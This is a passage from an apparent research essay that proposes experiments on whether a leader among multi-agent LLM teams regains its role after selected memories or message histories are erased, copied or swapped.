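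In this experiment the newcomer replaced the agent that received instructions, so the result is about how a new follower learns a leader's way of giving orders. A record of past messages helped, even without an explanation. The experiment can't show whether the newcomer would have accepted the specialist as leader, because the task gave only the specialist knowledge of treatments and left the observer no choice.

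A widely shared story about four chatting models that formed a hierarchy by their second day doesn't fill this gap, because it is an anecdote and the agents had been given personalities and roles. Agents with different assigned personalities will tend to rank themselves accordingly, and will do so again after a reset if the same descriptions are still in their prompts.

### Clearing one store at a time

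The direct test would start with a group in which one agent already directs the others, with nothing in any prompt about who leads. Researchers would save the whole run at that point, make several copies, erase something different in each, and let the agents continue.

| What the researchers erase | What can still identify the leader | What it would suggest if the same agent kept leading |
|---|---|---|
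| The leader's notes | Followers' notes, old messages | The others remembered it and brought it back |
| The followers' notes | Leader's notes, old messages | It reasserted itself, or they reread the messages |
| Both sets of notes | Old messages | The shared record was enough |
| The old messages | Both sets of notes | The notes were enough |
| All of these | Nothing | It won the position again from scratch |

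At least one copy should continue with nothing erased, since leaders also stop leading for other reasons, as agent_2 did. The last row also needs a baseline, because if one leader emerges in every team of five identical agents, the old leader will return by chance one time in five.

The researchers could have the former leader and another teammate ask a third agent to do two incompatible things, and record which it does. To check that the agent is responding to the sender and not to a better-written order, they could post the same instruction under the leader's name in one copy and under a teammate's in another. Counting how many of the former leader's instructions the others obey would be a poor measure by itself, because almost any agent would look like a leader. In AI Digest's figures for five Village agents, teammates followed through on 79% to 99% of each one's requests. The researchers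 could also record separately whether the former leader still gives orders unprompted, since it could stop while the others were still willing to obey.

Chu and colleagues showed that shuffling memories is a useful addition to erasing them. If researchers edited the followers' notes to name a different agent as leader, and the followers obeyed that agent, the position would depend on the notes and not on anything the leader could do.

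Most of the tools for testing this exist. The GLOSSOGEN platform can copy a run from any point, edit messages and swap in agents with a chosen history, and Alisch and colleagues restarted agents with one another's memories. Finding enough leaders to test is harder. Wang and colleagues saw one agent direct its team throughout in only five of 707 runs, and at that rate it would take about 4,200 runs to collect 30 such teams. Copying each of those runs many times would help, but 50 copies of one run would still provide evidence about only one leader.

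The researchers would also need each agent's solo score and its message count from before a leader emerged. If a leader regained its position after losing its memory, they could check whether it was the most capable member or only the one that had always posted the most.
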